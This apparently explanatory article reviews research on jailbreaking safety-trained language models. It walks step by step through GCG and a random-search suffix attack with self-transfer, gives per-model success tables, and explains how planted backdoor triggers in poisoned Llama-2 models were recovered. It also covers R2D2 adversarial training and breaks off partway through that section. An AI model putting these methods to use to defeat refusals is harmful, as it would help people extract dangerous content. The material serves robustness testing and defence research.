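# Simple adaptive attacks on safety-trained language models, and what they showed about robustness testing

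## Safety training, jailbreaks and how robustness was tested by early 2024

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer them as chatbots train them to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb or steal someone's identity. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack worked, and they treat a low percentage as evidence that a model is robust.

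Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, gave a reason to distrust low attack success rates. The three researchers, at the Swiss technical university EPFL, got nearly every leading model they tried to comply with all 50 harmful requests in their test set. Their methods were fairly simple: manually written prompts, a search that tries random changes to a short string, and features of the companies' own interfaces. Several of the models had looked robust under standard attacks. How much this proves depends on what the standard attacks were and how people counted success.

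### What safety training does

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. They first train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Some of this text is toxic or dangerous, and the model learns from that too. They then fine-tune the model, using a much smaller round of training on selected examples and on ratings of its answers. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It changes which answers are likely but doesn't reliably remove what the model learned in the first stage, so a jailbreak can still bring out harmful material.

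*Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, offers two explanations for why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. A model has to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to obey a harmless-looking instruction about how its answer should begin, even when it should refuse the request.

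The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which the model's general abilities extend further than its safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still relies on this account and attributes the gap to data. A model learns language and reasoning from a vast corpus, while safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it. If that is right, a model can refuse every jailbreak that resembles its training examples and still comply with one that doesn't, and a tester who tries only familiar jailbreaks will miss the weakness.

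### How an attack success rate is computed

The usual measure is the attack success rate. A tester takes a set of harmful requests, runs the attack on each one, and passes the answers to a judge, which may be a model, a rule or a person. The judge decides whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. If the attacker may try each request several times, and one success is enough, the rate over $N$ requests is

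$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{k} J(r_i, a_{i,k})$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th request, $a_{i,k}$ is the answer on the $k$-th attempt, and $J$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The number therefore depends on the requests, on the number of attempts and on the judge, as well as on the model.

Much of the early work took its requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of some 500 harmful instructions that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The list is repetitive. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) counted 24 requests for bomb-building instructions among its 520 entries. They selected 50 entries that cover the range with fewer duplicates, and the 2024 study uses this subset.

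The number of attempts can change an attack's measured success rate considerably. When Zou and colleagues tried a handful of attack strings on GPT-4, the best single string worked on 34.5% of 388 requests. The figure rose to 46.9% when a request counted as broken if any of the strings worked.

The judges, which decide whether an attack succeeded, differ even more. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, which sometimes takes a human to decide. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Jain and colleagues, used a cruder rule, under which an attack succeeds if the answer contains none of about thirty phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This rule counts a page of nonsense as a success and a full set of instructions as a failure if the answer also remarks that the task is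 illegal. Chao and colleagues had a language model read the request and score the answer from 1 to 10, where 10 means detailed and fully jailbroken.

### Next-token probabilities and GCG

The best-known automated attack of the time works directly on the probabilities from which a model produces its text. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

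$$\log p(y_1 \dots y_H \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_1 \dots y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1 \dots y_H$ is the phrase. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the token. Suppose a model that has just received a harmful request gives the word "Sure" a probability of 0.02 as its first token, and gives the next two tokens of an agreeable opening 0.90 and 0.95 once "Sure" is in place. The natural logarithms are about −3.91, −0.11 and −0.05, which add up to −4.07. Nearly all of the resistance sits in the first token. (The numbers are invented, but this is why the 2024 study could work with the log-probability of a single token such as "Sure".)

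Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the attack that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. The aim is to find the suffix that makes an affirmative opening as likely as possible. Formally, the attacker minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{affirmative opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

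The attack specifies only the opening of the model's reply, not the harmful content itself. Zou and colleagues found that a model that begins by agreeing tends to comply. They made the opening restate the request because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" likely by changing the subject to something harmless.

Finding the suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as one can the brightness of a pixel, and there are too many combinations of 20 tokens to try them all. GCG uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to a change in the input, to pick 256 promising replacements for each position. It then samples 512 candidate suffixes, each with one token replaced, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. The standard setting repeats this 500 times, so one request takes about 256,000 evaluations of the model.

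GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests against Vicuna-7B, an open model with little safety training, when it optimised a separate suffix for each request. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained model, it succeeded on 56. Chao and colleagues got a similar rate for GCG on Llama-2, 54% of their 50 requests. Their own attack, PAIR, uses one language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until another model complies. It succeeded on only 10% of requests against Llama-2 and 6% against each of two Claude models.

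GCG needs the model's weights, which the makers of GPT-4 and Claude do not release. Zou and colleagues therefore used a transfer attack, optimising suffixes on open models and sending them to the closed ones. Even when they counted an attack as successful if any of the suffixes worked, their success rate on Claude 2 was 2.1%. A reader of these papers at the start of 2024 could reasonably have concluded that Llama-2-Chat was hard to jailbreak and Claude 2 harder still.

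There was already a hint that this was too generous. One of the GCG researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording by hand each request on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The team also reported a few successes against Claude 2 after adding a manual step before the request. The paper, which was about an algorithm, mentioned these results only in passing and did not include them in its headline percentages.

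### Three kinds of test

A fixed prompt set is a list of attack prompts that predate the defence and that the tester replays unchanged. An unadapted attack uses an algorithm such as GCG in its standard form, which computes new prompts for the model under test but is not modified to suit the defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or modifies to defeat the particular defence under test.

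An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A developer's chatbot can be jailbroken with well-known role-playing prompts and with GCG suffixes. The developer fine-tunes the model on several hundred role-playing prompts until it refuses them, and adds a filter that blocks any message containing gibberish before it reaches the model. A tester then tries 50 harmful requests.

| Test | What the tester does | What happens | Successes |
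|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Replays published role-playing prompts | The model has learned to refuse prompts of this type | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Unadapted attack | Runs standard GCG | The filter blocks the gibberish suffixes | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Adaptive attack | Reads how the defence works, writes a new prompt in ordinary English and revises it after each refusal | The filter finds no gibberish, and the prompt resembles nothing in the fine-tuning data | 46 of 50 (92%) |

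The two low scores correctly show that the defence stops those prompts and that algorithm, which may be useful against an attacker who only copies jailbreaks from the internet. But the defence was built around the same inputs that the test contained, so the 0% result can't be generalised to other attackers.

A GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna and then sent to Claude 2 belongs nearer to the first row, even though an algorithm produced it, because it was a fixed string that nobody had adjusted to Claude 2.

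Testers had practical reasons to prefer fixed prompt sets and standard algorithms. A fixed prompt set is easy to run and lets testers compare models on identical inputs, and a standard algorithm is reproducible. An adaptive attack takes skilled people, and its result depends partly on how good they are and how long they keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that tests of language-model defences still mostly used old prompts or generic algorithms run with little computing power. They wrote that the field was in this respect worse off than research on image classifiers had been ten years earlier.

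### The precedent of image classifiers

Research on adversarial examples offers a comparison. These are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers proposed many defences, and many did well in their designers' own tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven worked mainly by making gradients useless, which blocked the standard attacks that follow gradients but left the underlying weakness in place. With attacks that worked around the broken gradients, the team defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. One defence recoded the pixel values and added adversarial training (training on attacks generated along the way). Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues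 reproduced that figure with the original attack, then cut it to 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the recoding kept about 47%, so the recoding had made the classifier weaker while making it look stronger. The 47% also shows that adaptive attacks don't defeat every defence completely, and the team could not refute the original claims for the two defences that did not depend on broken gradients.

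Defenders began to run adaptive attacks on their own work, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Those evaluations often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those the defenders had tried, and used only known tools. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An attack is therefore adaptive only relative to a particular defence. GCG was not adapted to any particular defence, and a prompt that one researcher tailored to one model is an ordinary fixed prompt when another researcher reuses it on a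 different model.

### The design of the 2024 study

Andriushchenko and colleagues took their definition of an adaptive attack from Tramèr and colleagues, who describe it as one "specifically designed to target a given defense". In most of the 2024 cases, the only defence is the model's own safety training, so adapting the attack means finding the weaknesses of a particular model behind a particular interface.

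All of the jailbreak experiments share the same basic design. The test set is the 50-request subset of AdvBench. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. The main prompt template combines a set of rules for the model's answer, the harmful request, and a suffix. The researchers tuned this template by hand on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then used it on other models and changed it where it worked poorly. They customised their attacks for each model but not for each request. All 50 requests go into the same fixed text, and an automatic search chooses any suffix that differs between requests.

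Using the same template for every request makes the results more informative. If someone rewrites the prompt for each request, they can do part of the model's work or succeed on one item through persistence alone. A template that works on all 50 requests points to a weakness in the model's safety training as a whole.

The 100% figure means that for each of the 50 requests, at least one attempt produced an answer that GPT-4 scored 10. Other attempts may have failed, and some attacks used many restarts. A score of 10 also doesn't establish that the instructions in the answer are accurate or would work if someone followed them. How far to trust a model as a judge is a separate question, and other researchers have since counted some of the results again.

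Each of the 50 requests accounts for two percentage points of the success rate. Chao and colleagues selected the requests by hand, but even if they were a random sample of harmful requests, 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 94%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the main argument, because a model is not robust if attacks succeed on 94% of requests. It would matter to anyone using the numbers to rank models.

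The attacks also assumed different kinds of access. A threat model states what an attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. Athalye and colleagues insisted that a robustness claim means little without one. Some of the 2024 attacks need the log-probabilities of possible next tokens, which anyone can read from an open model and which OpenAI's interface showed in part. Anthropic's interface showed none, but it let users write the first words of Claude's answer, and the attack on several Claude models used this technique, called prefilling. The study's 100% results therefore come from several threat models. Andriushchenko and colleagues regard this variety as the main finding. They argue that different models are vulnerable to different attacks, so a fixed suite of attacks that ignores the differences will overestimate robustness.

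*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* first appeared as a preprint in April 2024. Andriushchenko and colleagues presented it as a poster at an AI safety workshop at ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference. At that stage, the abstract reported a success rate of "nearly 100%" for the models attacked through log-probabilities, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, and R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. ICLR, another major conference, accepted the paper for 2025. The final abstract reports a rate of 100%, replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4o, and adds four open models, the largest of which is Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B. The researchers also released their code, logs and successful prompts so that others could check the results.

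## Llama-2-Chat: random search over a suffix, and self-transfer

By early 2024, Llama-2-Chat had a reputation as one of the hardest open models to jailbreak. Meta released it in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Chao and colleagues measured GCG's 54% success rate on the smallest. For the two larger models, Andriushchenko and colleagues quote GCG rates of 30% and 38% from HarmBench, a public benchmark of jailbreak attacks. HarmBench uses different requests and a different judge, so the lower rates don't show that the larger models were safer. Neither PAIR nor a successor that explores a tree of rewordings got above 15% on any of the three models.

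Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) roughly reproduced the figure for the 7B model in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*. They ran GCG on it again with the first 100 requests in AdvBench and got success rates between 39% and 45%, depending on the judge. They also found that two other attacks had looked stronger than they were because their designers had left out the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. With the system prompt restored, both attacks failed on every request against Llama-2 and Llama-3.

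One earlier attack had done better than GCG. It used a language model to rewrite requests in persuasive terms, and its reported success rate on the 7B model was 92% with up to ten attempts per request, but 46% with only one. The best published rate on the two larger models was below 40%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on all three sizes, with Meta's own safety-oriented system prompt in place.

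### Random search step by step

On Llama-2-Chat the main prompt template alone fails on all 50 requests. The attack therefore adds a suffix and searches for one that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure". As a formula, the aim is

$$\max_{s}\ \log p(\text{Sure} \mid T(r, s))$$

where $r$ is the harmful request, $s$ is the suffix, and $T(r, s)$ is the complete prompt with both inserted. The search works as follows:

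1. Start with a suffix of 25 tokens and read the log-probability of "Sure" as the first token of the answer.
2. Choose a random position in the suffix and replace a few adjacent tokens there with random ones.
3. Read the log-probability again. If it has gone up, keep the new suffix, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat this up to 10,000 times, but stop early if the attack succeeds.

If a run fails, the attacker can start again, up to ten times in all. In most cases one run was enough.

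Random search is an old method. The EPFL researchers cite a paper on it from 1963, and they had used it before against image classifiers. Unlike GCG, it needs no gradients, only one probability per try, so it takes less memory and doesn't require access to the model's internals. It also targets a single token, "Sure", instead of a whole affirmative phrase, and the template specifies the rest of the opening. The researchers tried other affirmative words in place of "Sure" and saw no improvement.

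A toy run shows how the search makes progress. Each letter stands for a token, the suffix has six tokens rather than 25, and the numbers are invented.

| Try | Suffix | Log-probability of "Sure" | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E F | −9.2 | 0.010% | |
| 1 | A **G H** D E F | −8.1 | 0.030% | Keep |
| 2 | A G H D **J K** | −8.9 | 0.014% | Reject |
| 3 | A G H **L M** F | −5.3 | 0.50% | Keep |
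| 4 | **N P** H L M F | −5.6 | 0.37% | Reject |
| 5 | A G **Q R** M F | −2.3 | 10% | Keep |
| 6 | A G Q R **S T** | −0.4 | 67% | Keep |

The first change raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.010% to 0.030%. The model would still refuse practically every time, so the improvement is visible in the log-probability but not in the answers, and the search can build on it. The search rejects the suffix in try 4 because it is slightly worse than the best so far, though far better than the starting one. Because the search never accepts a worse suffix, a run can get stuck, which is one reason to allow restarts.

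### Why so few tries are enough

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^{25}$ possible suffixes of 25 tokens, or roughly $10^{112}$. Ten full runs try at most 100,000 of them. If exactly one suffix worked and the attacker guessed blindly, the chance of finding it would be less than 1 in $10^{107}$.

Each change the search keeps becomes the starting point for the next, so the gains multiply. In the toy run, the four accepted changes raise the probability by factors of about 3, 16, 20 and 7, or more than 6,000 times in total.

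Random search only works if helpful changes are fairly common. There are about 800,000 ways to change a single token in a 25-token suffix (25 positions times 32,000 alternatives), and even more ways to change several adjacent tokens. A run of 10,000 tries equals only about 1% of the number of single-token changes, and those tries have to include a series of improvements. If only a handful of changes helped at each stage, the search would almost always stall.

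Working suffixes also seem to be plentiful. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes and drew new suffixes from it without any search. On open models that weren't used to produce the original suffixes, they report success rates comparable to those of the leading optimisation attacks. They counted a request as a success if any of several sampled suffixes worked, so the result doesn't show that a typical suffix works. It does suggest that working suffixes share a pattern that a model can learn, which would be odd if they were isolated accidents among $10^{112}$ strings.

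The search's starting point matters too. Sun and colleagues measured how unlikely an agreeable opening was before any search, as a negative log-likelihood (lower means likelier). Without any optimisation, adding a short handwritten suffix and choosing an opening closer to each model's usual style lowered the average from 2.22 to 0.73 on Llama-2-7B and from 3.13 to 0.54 on Llama-3-8B. The EPFL template may do something similar. It doesn't break Llama-2 on its own, but it can start the search where small changes to the suffix have an effect.

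The Llama results provide some evidence for this. The EPFL researchers also had a second template, which shows the model a harmful answer to imitate. Both templates scored 0% on Llama-2-7B by themselves. With search and self-transfer added, the main template reached 100% and the second only 76%. A tester who tried the templates alone would have seen no difference between them.

### Self-transfer

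Random search from a fresh suffix succeeded on only about half of the requests to Llama-2-7B, roughly the same as GCG had achieved. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 50% in their tables and 48% in their text, a difference of one request.

They closed the gap with self-transfer. They first ran the search on an easier harmful request, then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder requests on the same model. Suppose the last suffix in the toy run came from an easy request. On a harder one, a fresh suffix might start at a log-probability of −11.5, or a probability of 0.001%, while the transferred suffix might start at −3.0, or 5%. The search then has to raise the log-probability by much less, and sometimes the transferred suffix works unchanged.

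Self-transfer raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B to 100%, and one run per request was enough. Suffixes found on the 7B model also worked to some extent on the 13B model, but the researchers got their best results by repeating the procedure for each size.

A suffix tuned to one request can help with another, though it isn't obvious why. The best evidence comes from GCG suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

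Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect to the last few tokens before the model's answer. These formatting tokens mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins, and they are the same for every request. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, almost every jailbreak that had worked failed. Blocking other routes made much less difference. They also copied the internal signals at these tokens from a successful prompt into a failed prompt with the same request, which turned most of the failures into successes.

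They describe the suffix as hijacking these tokens. It contributes so much to the model's internal state there that the harmful request contributes very little. The suffixes that did this most strongly also worked on the most requests. If the suffix works mainly by outweighing the request, it makes sense that its effect depends little on what the request is.

These experiments used a different algorithm and mostly a 2-billion-parameter model, with no handwritten template, so they can't establish what happens in Llama-2. But their results are consistent with how self-transfer behaves. A typical suffix works on only a small share of other requests, so reusing it unchanged would usually fail, but it can still be a much better starting point than random tokens.

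### Results on the open models

The table gives results for the open models that had no special adversarial training. The first three columns of figures use the GPT-4 judge. The last two show how the strongest attack on each model scored under two other judges, the rule that looks for typical refusal phrases and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With self-transfer | Strongest attack, refusal-phrase rule | Strongest attack, Llama Guard 2 |
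|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0% | – | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 0% | – | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 100% | – | 98% | 98% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | – | 98% | 86% |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | – | 96% | 96% |
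| Nemotron-4-340B | 100% | – | – | 92% | – |

The template alone failed on every request for both Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3-8B. Adding random search, without self-transfer, broke Llama-3 on all 50 requests but Llama-2 on only half. The models therefore differed greatly in robustness, even though both have a zero in the first column. Since the success rate on Llama-3 was already 100%, self-transfer only reduced the number of iterations. On Gemma-7B, each added component raised the success rate further.

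The last four models needed little or no search. Andriushchenko and colleagues left them out of their main evaluation because their developers had probably not trained them against even simple jailbreaks. The attack on Mistral-7B used a slightly shortened template. Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest model in the table, complied on the first attempt with every request placed in the template, so size alone did not protect it.

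The choice of judge changes the figures by up to 14 percentage points but not the conclusion, because even the lowest score for Llama-2-7B, 88%, is far above GCG's rate on the same 50 requests. The choice matters much more for the second template. Its success rate on Llama-2-7B was 76% with GPT-4 as the judge but only 16% with the refusal-phrase rule, so a single judge would be a poor basis for that result.

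Sun and colleagues ran a stricter check by replaying the 50 suffixes that the EPFL team had published, giving each one a single attempt. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, a newer version of Llama Guard, and GPT-4 with instructions to fail any answer that lacked real detail. The suffixes still succeeded on 88% to 98% of requests on Vicuna and Mistral. On Llama-2-7B the rate was 62% with the first two judges and 36% with GPT-4, and on Llama-3-8B it was between 14% and 18%.

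That is far below 100%. Extra restarts don't explain the gap, at least for Llama-2-7B, where one run per request had been enough. A likelier reason is that the search stops at the first success, so it selects suffixes that worked once in one exact setup, some of which will have worked only narrowly. Sun and colleagues ran the models with their default settings, under which Llama models choose tokens partly at random. They also used each model's default system prompt, whereas the EPFL team had given Llama-3 the safety prompt written for Llama-2. The suffixes may therefore have been tested with a slightly different input from the one they were tuned on.

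The replay is evidence against reading the 100% figure to mean that anyone can paste the attack's prompts into a Llama model and rely on them to work. We learn little from it about an attacker who can run the search, because that person can search again in the new setup. A model's robustness should be judged against the attacker who can run the search.

Researchers disagree about whether a filter could catch these prompts. Such filters usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, as it does with gibberish. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, report that the random-search suffixes have high perplexity and are easy to detect. Sun and colleagues report an average perplexity of about 31 for the same attack, far below the 485 at which their filter would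 block a message. The two teams may have measured different stretches of text. Most of the EPFL prompt is ordinary English, so 25 strange tokens would have little effect on the perplexity of the whole prompt. A filter that checked short stretches separately would be more likely to catch them.

A perplexity filter would not stop random search in general, though. Zheng and colleagues applied the same accept-if-better rule to whole examples rather than tokens. Their prompt shows the model several harmful requests with answers, and each step of the search swaps one example for another from a prepared pool, so the text stays readable. Combined with a trick that exploits the model's chat formatting, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests, and mostly on more than 95%, against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B without multiple restarts. Adding a perplexity filter to Llama-2-7B didn't change the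 success rate much.

### Suffix length and cost

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested different suffix lengths on Gemma-7B with a limit of 1,000 iterations. Suffixes of 25 tokens worked best. Shorter ones did worse, and so did longer ones, even though a longer suffix gives the search more tokens to adjust.

They give two reasons for the decline. First, longer suffixes were harder to optimise, and on average ended with a lower log-probability for "Sure". This is a limit of the search, because in principle a longer suffix can do anything a shorter one can. Second, very long suffixes pulled the model off topic. With 60 tokens, the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. These suffixes had the lowest attack success rate of any length tested, although their log-probability was not the lowest. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes work by drowning out the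 request. If these suffixes work the same way, the 60-token ones may drown it out so thoroughly that the model no longer answers it.

The experiment covered one model and few iterations, so 25 is a sensible default but may not be the best length in every case.

The search takes little compute, and nearly all of the time goes to running the model once per iteration. On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor, or about a third of a second each. With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations, which take about a minute, and fewer than 10% needed 4,000. The researchers put the total for all 50 requests at no more than a few hours, compared with more than 17 hours if every request had needed 4,000 iterations.

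For a typical request, standard GCG needs more than a thousand times as many evaluations of the model as the EPFL attack. Sun and colleagues estimate that finding a suffix takes a few minutes with the EPFL attack and more than five hours with GCG on the same type of processor.

The comparison makes random search look somewhat better than it is, because people had already spent time on the template. Sun and colleagues list this human effort as the method's main drawback. GCG starts from the bare request and needs no such preparation. But someone has to write the template only once. Each new request then takes very little work, and self-transfer reduces that work further because every suffix already found is a possible starting point for the next request.

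### Finding hidden triggers in poisoned models

The EPFL researchers also used random search to win a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The task was to find trojans, secret strings that switch off a model's safety training. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the human ratings used to train the model, adding the string to harmful requests and rewarding the model for complying with them. The trained model then refuses harmful requests unless the string is present.

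In the contest described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), the organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B and planted a different trigger in each. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make it answer harmful requests in general. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The team with the lowest sum of average scores across the five models won.

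This resembles the search for a jailbreak suffix, but one string has to work for every request. Scoring a candidate is also slower, because the model must answer a batch of requests before the reward model can rate the answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found plain random search over all 32,001 vocabulary tokens too inefficient, so they looked for a way to narrow the set first.

They used the fact that all five models came from the same base model. A language model represents each token as a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and training adjusts these vectors. The tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so their vectors should move further than most. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how far apart the two vectors for each token were, and listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. A token from either model's trigger should be on that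 list. To find the trigger tokens of one model in particular, they kept only the tokens that appeared on all four lists comparing it with the others:

$$\text{cand}(M_r) = \bigcap_{s \neq r} \text{top-}k(M_r, M_s)$$

Here $M_r$ is the model under examination, $M_s$ is one of the other four, and $\text{top-}k$ lists the $k$ tokens whose vectors differ most between the two models. A token that belongs only to another model's trigger should rank high only in the comparison with that model, so the intersection should exclude it.

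This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models. For the first model, the researchers used longer lists, of 3,000 tokens, which left 480 candidates. They then searched for triggers of five tokens, the length that worked best.

| Candidate tokens | Possible five-token triggers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,001 (full vocabulary) | 3.4 × 10²² | – |
| 480 (first model) | 2.5 × 10¹³ | About 1.3 billion times |
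| 62 (largest set for the other four) | 9.2 × 10⁸ | About 37 trillion times |
| 33 (smallest set) | 3.9 × 10⁷ | About 860 trillion times |

Even 39 million possibilities are too many to test one by one, because each test requires generating a batch of answers, so random search was still needed. But nearly all of the reduction in the number of possibilities came from knowing how the models had been made.

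The official scores, from Rando and colleagues, were as follows:

| Entry | Total score |
|---|---|
| No trigger | 12.0 |
| Third place | −20.4 |
| Second place | −29.7 |
| EPFL team (first place) | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

The winning entry closed about 91% of the gap in score between no trigger and the real ones. For some models the team also used gradients to choose candidates, so the entry wasn't a pure test of random search on the reduced set of tokens. On the fourth model, using gradients produced a trigger that scored better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. When Andriushchenko and colleagues later re-evaluated the entries, using only their gradient-free method, they scored −30.2, against −29.2 for the runner-up.

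That margin is small, and the runner-up had also compared the token vectors across models. The third-placed team had not made this comparison and used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates its best candidates. It did reasonably well on four of the models but found nothing useful for the fifth, which accounts for most of its distance from second place. Knowledge of how the models were trained seems to have mattered more than the choice of search algorithm.

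A company checking its own model for trojans could rarely use this method, because it needs several models with the same origin and different triggers. Rando and colleagues consider such a set unlikely in practice. They also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the triggers strong, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough for a successful attack. With less poisoned data, the trigger tokens might move less and be harder to identify.

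## R2D2: a model adversarially trained against one attack

Random search over a suffix broke every Llama model in the 2024 study but barely worked on R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained against GCG. In its developers' tests, R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other model. Andriushchenko and colleagues still got it to comply with all 50 requests, and most of the increase in the attack's success rate came from using a different prompt template.

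### HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 alongside a benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defences. The team, from the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit), several universities and Microsoft, wanted results that other researchers could compare. They counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. They also found that attack success rates could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens a model generates before the judge evaluates the answer, a setting most papers had neglected. HarmBench fixes this number at 512.

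The benchmark contains 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image. Of the 400 text-only requests, 200 resemble those in AdvBench, 100 refer to a supplied background passage, and 100 ask for copyrighted material. Mazeika and colleagues used the benchmark to compare 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences.

The main judge is a version of Llama-2-13B that the team trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels on 93% of about 600 answers, compared with 88% for the EPFL team's GPT-4 judge and 70% for a rule based on refusal phrases. HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to carry out the request, even if the content is wrong, so that a model doesn't look safe merely because it is incompetent.

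HarmBench also counts repeated attempts differently from the EPFL study, averaging success over all the prompts an attack produces. If an attack produces five versions of a request and one works, HarmBench records 20% for that request, while the EPFL team would record a success.

Andriushchenko and colleagues call HarmBench's attacks "static", which is only partly fair. Some are fixed prompts, such as jailbreaks that users had shared online, but many generate new prompts for each open model. GCG computes new suffixes, PAIR and its tree-searching successor TAP rewrite the request after each refusal, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. HarmBench's weakness is that nobody adapts these algorithms to the defence being tested.

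Mazeika and colleagues considered adaptive attacks vital for testing defences that sit around a model, such as filters, but thought the robustness of the model itself could be "more easily ascertained with a pre-existing battery of attacks". R2D2 is a good test of this view because all of its protection is inside the model.

### Training R2D2 step by step

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is a form of adversarial training. Jain and colleagues had earlier added a fixed set of harmful prompts to a model's training, with poor results. A fixed set loses its value once the model learns to refuse those prompts, because an attacker can look for new ones. R2D2's developers therefore kept updating the attacks as the model changed.

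The obstacle was computing time, since GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100 processor to produce one prompt for a 7B model. R2D2's training uses eight prompts in each of 500 steps, so starting from scratch each time would take 4,000 searches, or more than 1,300 processor-hours. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this with a pool of 180 test cases, each pairing an attack prompt with the affirmative opening the prompt is meant to produce. The prompts stay in the pool between steps, so GCG can improve an old one instead of starting again.

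Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each prompt against the current model.
3. Compute the model's losses on the eight updated prompts and on a batch of ordinary conversations.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total loss.

Every 50 steps, the procedure also resets 20% of the pool, which keeps the prompts varied.

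The total loss is the sum of an "away" loss, a "toward" loss and an ordinary fine-tuning loss. For a single test case, the first two are:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x)\bigr) \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

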